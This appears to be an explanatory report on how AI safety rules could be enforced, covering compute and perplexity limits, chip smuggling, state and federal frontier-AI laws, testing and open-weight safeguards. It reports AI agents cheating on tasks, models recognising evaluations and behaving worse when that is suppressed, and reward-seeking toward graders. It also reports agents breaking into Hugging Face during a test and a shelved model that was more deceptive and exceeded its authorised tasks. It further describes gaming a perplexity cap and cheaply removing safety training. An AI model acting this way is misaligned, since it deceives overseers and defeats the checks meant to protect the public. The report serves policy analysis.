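They suggest using perplexity, a yardstick from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

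This would allow an artifact check, in which an inspector with access to the model could run it on secret passages without knowing how many chips the developer had used. A more efficient training method would not loosen the limit, because the test measures the result of training rather than the computing power used.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

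He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer facing a perplexity limit has to make its model appear worse, which is usually easier than making it appear better. It could make all the model's predictions less confident without changing which token it ranks first. An inspector with full access to the model might notice this, but one who could only send it questions over the internet might not.

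Efficient training can produce a capable model within a compute limit, and a perplexity limit doesn't catch abilities that text prediction fails to measure. Applying both limits would close some of the gaps, but a developer could still stay within both and use reinforcement learning to build a model that was dangerous in a particular field.

### What happened to the ban on exporting chips

Chip export controls are the best real-world evidence on whether governments can control the hardware used for training. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800, which fell just outside the rule because they exchanged data more slowly than its leading chips, but were still good enough to train advanced models. The government extended the licence requirement to them in October 2023.

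People can't copy chips the way they copied PGP, but smugglers can hide them among lawful shipments. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Its members had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, more than the 3,200 needed for a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

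On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, so a chip that smugglers had relabelled to get past the ban could soon be exported legally. As with encryption, commercial pressure affected how long the rule lasted.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range is evidence of weak monitoring. The Commerce Department has had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, although smugglers often send chips through that region.

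In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. Nvidia could have complied even if its chips were smuggled, because a seller may not know where a chip goes after the first buyer resells it.

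The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. In one method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a secret key, and the computer measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer.

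A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. The response time could therefore show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore was not in Beijing, over 4,000 kilometres away. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine. It also doesn't cover chips already sold without the feature, unless an update can add it.

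Nvidia developed optional software for checking a chip's location in 2025. Chinese regulators had already summoned the company that July to ask whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", which Nvidia denied. Buyers may avoid chips that report to a foreign company, much as few people wanted telephones with the Clipper chip. A location check also does not show what a chip is computing. For years Chinese companies could lawfully rent advanced chips in other countries, and a location check would not have flagged those chips.

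Despite these leaks, China's largest data centres are still much smaller than America's. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the site has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

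American controls on chips and chipmaking machines probably explain part of this gap. They cannot explain all of it, because China's government has also discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia products, and Huawei might have trailed Nvidia anyway. Still, smugglers have evidently not supplied enough chips to close the gap.

But a country can be far behind in total capacity and still have much more than a forbidden run would need. If Colossus 2 had the computing power of a million H100s, Horinger would have the power of 70,000. Under the assumptions above, Horinger could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about four days.

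## Requiring safe frontier models: what inspectors can check

An inspector could count the chips at Horinger and estimate how large a model they might train, but not how that model would behave. A safety mandate for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, depends on that behaviour. American laws and bills on frontier models contain five kinds of duty, and an enforcer would check each differently.

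| Duty | What an enforcer examines | What compliance shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The developer's website | Almost nothing |
| Report incidents | Reports, and complaints from staff or victims | That nobody has noticed and reported a serious failure |
| Secure the weights | Premises, access records, attempted break-ins | Who can get hold of it, but not how it behaves |
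| Pass tests | The model's answers and actions | How it behaved in those tests |
| Be safe | No agreed method yet | What the public most wants to know |

Weights are a model's parameters. In general, the duties that are cheapest to check reveal the least about the model.

### A plan on a website

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it uses outside assessors. This requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. When they release such a model, they must also publish a report stating its intended uses and summarising their risk assessments.

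An official can check that a framework exists by opening the developer's website. But SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and precautions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that California trusts companies to design the precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

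A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. If a company has promised to test every new model for hacking ability and skips one, the state's attorney general can sue. To prove the violation, the state would need the company's records, because it can't tell from a finished model which tests the company ran. Companies also have a reason to keep their promises vague, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" testing. And a company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

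The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

SB 53 may also not cover many of the models it was written for, since most of the 2026 Claude models fell below its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of covered models, and must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model meets it. They can't currently do this by examining the model.

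New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

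### Incidents that somebody has to notice

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours. California's deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover an incident in July. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report.

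SB 53 also defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody. If the company had to report it, that was probably under a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A prosecutor might have to prove both points just to show that the company owed the state a report.

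The Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027. A low total could mean that models are behaving well, that companies are not looking hard for failures, or that few failures meet the definition.

Employees can help with this problem. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not pay people who come forward.

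### Guarding the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but does not say how strong the protection must be.

A regulator that did set a security level could check much of it by ordinary means. Inspectors could read the list of people with access, compare it with the computers' logs and hire professionals to attempt a break-in. Some protections are easy to measure. If a developer limits the traffic leaving its most sensitive computers to one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy a terabyte over the network, which gives staff time to notice.

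This makes security one of the easier substantive duties to enforce. Preventing theft also supports the other rules, because a thief is unlikely to follow them. But a well-guarded model may still help a customer plan an attack, and its developer may still lose control of it.

### What a test can compare

A laboratory can test a seat belt by pulling on it until it breaks, but inspectors can't test a model's weights in a similar way. Training adjusts a vast number of parameters together until the model's outputs score well, and no single parameter makes the model honest or stops it from helping with a weapon. Inspectors therefore have to give the model tasks and observe what it does, which shows them only a sample of its behaviour.

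Gray Swan, a security startup, launched a public comparison of this kind in early December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent, for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

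With differences this large, a regulator could identify the worst models and require their developers to improve them before release. One of Google's models cheated nearly eight times as often as the other, so a model's maker is a poor guide to how often it cheats. A regulator would have to test every model, and probably every major update.

The tests provide less evidence about whether the best model is safe. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent would cheat about eight times in a thousand tasks like Gray Swan's, and nobody can be sure how it would behave on very different ones. A developer that learned the test scenarios could also train its model to behave well only in those.

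Rare but serious failures need far more testing. By the same formula used for bomblets, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a model does something dangerous less than once in a million tasks. That may be feasible, because testing doesn't destroy the model and a tester can run many copies at once. But the calculation works only if the test tasks are a fair sample of real use, including deliberate attempts to misuse the model.

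### When a model recognises the test

Tests become less informative if the model can tell them from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges. Models have become much more capable since then.

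Recognising a test matters most if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it can. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model behaved worse in some of the tests. Its ordinary scores had therefore made it look somewhat better behaved than it was.

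The problem could grow if training teaches models to please their graders. Such a model may do well in a safety test and behave differently when nobody is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

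A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They apparently recognized that they were in a test but attacked another company anyway.

A ban on defeat devices, like the one Volkswagen broke, would do little to stop models recognising tests, because a model might do so even if its developer had not designed it to. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and developers can monitor models in real use, but monitoring finds a failure only after it has begun and may require reading customers' conversations.

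### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, might one day let inspectors check a model without relying on its behaviour. Researchers have recently become more hopeful about this. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90 percent of the neurons, or small units, in one open language model have one main job, if strong positive and negative signals count separately. Cammarata argues that the standard view, in which each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, was mostly wrong. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) similarly reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

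This would give inspectors a better list of parts, but a model's behaviour depends on how large numbers of neurons work together. Knowing that one neuron responds to deception does not show whether the model will deceive a user, since a model also needs the concept to recognise a scam or summarise a crime novel. For now, interpretability is most useful for finding problems to investigate, as in the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed that the ordinary test scores were too favourable. No regulator could yet use such methods to certify that a model is safe. Inspectors would also need access to the weights, which developers of closed models seldom give to outsiders.

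### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic has claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is one of the most informative attempts so far to check a developer's claim that its models are safe.

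METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. This reassurance weakens as models become more capable, so a favourable audit in July is little evidence that a model released the following spring is safe.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. So a regulator that required Anthropic to prove its models were well aligned would have had no good way to tell whether it had.

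The review also shows why an auditor needs more than published documents. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the full version for five years, but an inspector would have to request it.

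### Three bills and their inspectors

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a model has to meet a government standard.

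| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

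The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* traces the FRONTIER Act to a 269-page draft from June called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's rules on frameworks and reports closely followed the states' rules. The draft's main addition was a system of independent auditors who would "regularly evaluate the adequacy" of companies' efforts to reduce risk, as the legal research group LawAI put it. These auditors would have to judge whether a company's plan is good enough, while California's law mainly requires the company to have a plan and follow it.

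Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act resembles European type approval for cars. Breaches would be easy to find, because selling a model without approval would be illegal whether or not the model was safe. It would be harder to ensure that approved models are safe. If developers could choose and pay the organisations that test their models, they might favour lenient ones, as carmakers could in Europe.

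Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. A check at the point of sale would have missed the July incidents, which involved models under test. The arrangement is similar to the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. The bill also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

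The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Of all the bills, this provision comes closest to a plain duty to be safe, and enforcing it would not require examining the model to determine whether it is safe. A company such as Hugging Face would have to show that the model had harmed it, but not explain what had gone wrong inside. Victims also have a strong incentive to look for breaches. But liability applies only after the harm, and even a very rich company could not pay for a catastrophe.

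All three bills assume that somebody knows how to run the necessary tests. Commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits depend on methods "that do not yet exist". METR's difficulties with Anthropic's report support this warning. But Gray Swan's tracker shows that some tests do exist, so a regulator could start with those and add others later.

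Funding also limits what inspectors can check. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body, has a budget of $15 million a year, and the June draft would have raised it to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The current budget is slightly less than the government spends on enforcing vehicle safety. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, CAISI could pay for 30 people with its current budget. That would be six evaluators for each of five companies, with nobody left to develop new tests.

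The bills' supporters and the companies disagree about how much of this should be compulsory. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They also wanted compulsory, independent audits. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

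### What has already changed companies' plans

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests.

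The case shows that a test can stop the release of a commercially valuable model, and that a developer may be able to produce a better one within weeks. But no American law required GPT-6.1 Astra to pass. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results. SB 53 can make a company's published standards binding, so releasing a model that breached them could have cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation. That is little compared with the revenue from a leading model, and the company could have changed the standard instead.

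Outside audits are also becoming common, although no federal statute requires developers to hire external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. The companies still have reason to take the December deadline seriously, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

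Pressure of this kind can work faster than legislation, but it is harder for outsiders to judge. A statute would specify what an auditor must examine, who may read the report and what happens to a company that fails. Without such rules, a company could meet a deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it little access. SB 53's publication and reporting duties and the EU's requirements for general-purpose models are legally binding, but neither law sets a score that a model must reach.

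### Safeguards that a user can remove

All these checks work better when the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own computers. The developer can then filter requests, watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or switch the model off.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. The developer's filters are separate programs, and users who run the model on their own computers can leave them out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. The refusals usually depend on a small amount of training at the end, which leaves the model's earlier knowledge in place. In 2023, researchers from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a model that Meta had published. Meta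 had spent far more to train the model.

A design requirement then has the same problem as the emission controls on diesel pickups. An inspector can test the model on the day of release and find that it complies, but a month later thousands of altered copies can be circulating, and the regulator can't recall the original. Many of the leading open-weight models also come from Chinese companies that American inspectors cannot visit. SB 53 requires developers to describe their security only for unreleased weights, so a company may publish its weights if it also publishes the required reports.

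A mandate could require safeguards that survive tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the text used to train small models. The models then resisted considerable retraining on the subject because they had little knowledge to recover. But they could still use such information if a user supplied it. The method is also harder to apply to skills such as programming, which attackers and ordinary users both need.

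An inspector could check this kind of requirement by trying to remove the model's safeguards before it is released. This would test the model itself, and more strictly than asking the intact model a list of questions. But if no developer could build a capable model that passed, the requirement would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of capable models.

### A cap on the growth of capabilities

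The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI another power that could turn a mandate into a ban. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs they use to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, and conclude that it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

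A developer might fully document its next model, secure its weights and pass every safety test, and still have to wait because the model was too large an improvement. Such a limit works like a ban, since the only design change that would make the model legal is making it less capable. If CAISI set the permitted growth at zero, progress would stop completely at every company it supervised. The agency could later raise the limit without a new law, which neither the Sanders bill's permanent ban nor a treaty would allow.

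A limit on growth has one advantage over a ban on superintelligence, which is that the enforcer only has to compare a system with the developer's previous model, not decide whether it surpasses humanity. But the choice of test matters. If the old model scored 95 percent and the new one scores 99 percent, the improvement looks small, but the test may be too easy to show the difference. As with a perplexity limit, a developer close to the limit would also benefit from a low score.

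A limit on growth could also block a weaker model while allowing a stronger one. Suppose the agency allowed capability to triple at most each year on some agreed scale. A leading company could go from 100 to 250, but a smaller rival could not go from 10 to 40, even though its new model would still be much less capable than the leader's old one.

Limits on inputs such as chips would be easier to check, but they would limit capabilities only loosely. If a company could double its computing power each year and training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, its effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year. If its computing power were frozen, the increase would still be sixfold, unless the freeze also slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

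Fully automated research might be the easiest thing for evaluators who work inside a company to detect. They could see whether people were choosing the experiments and reading the results, or just approving whatever the AI proposed. Inspectors who visited once a year and read the logs would find this much harder to judge.

Most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, developers would by then be getting about 15 times as much from the same computing power. Evaluators would be inspecting models very different from those the sponsors had in mind, and might first need to build new tests.
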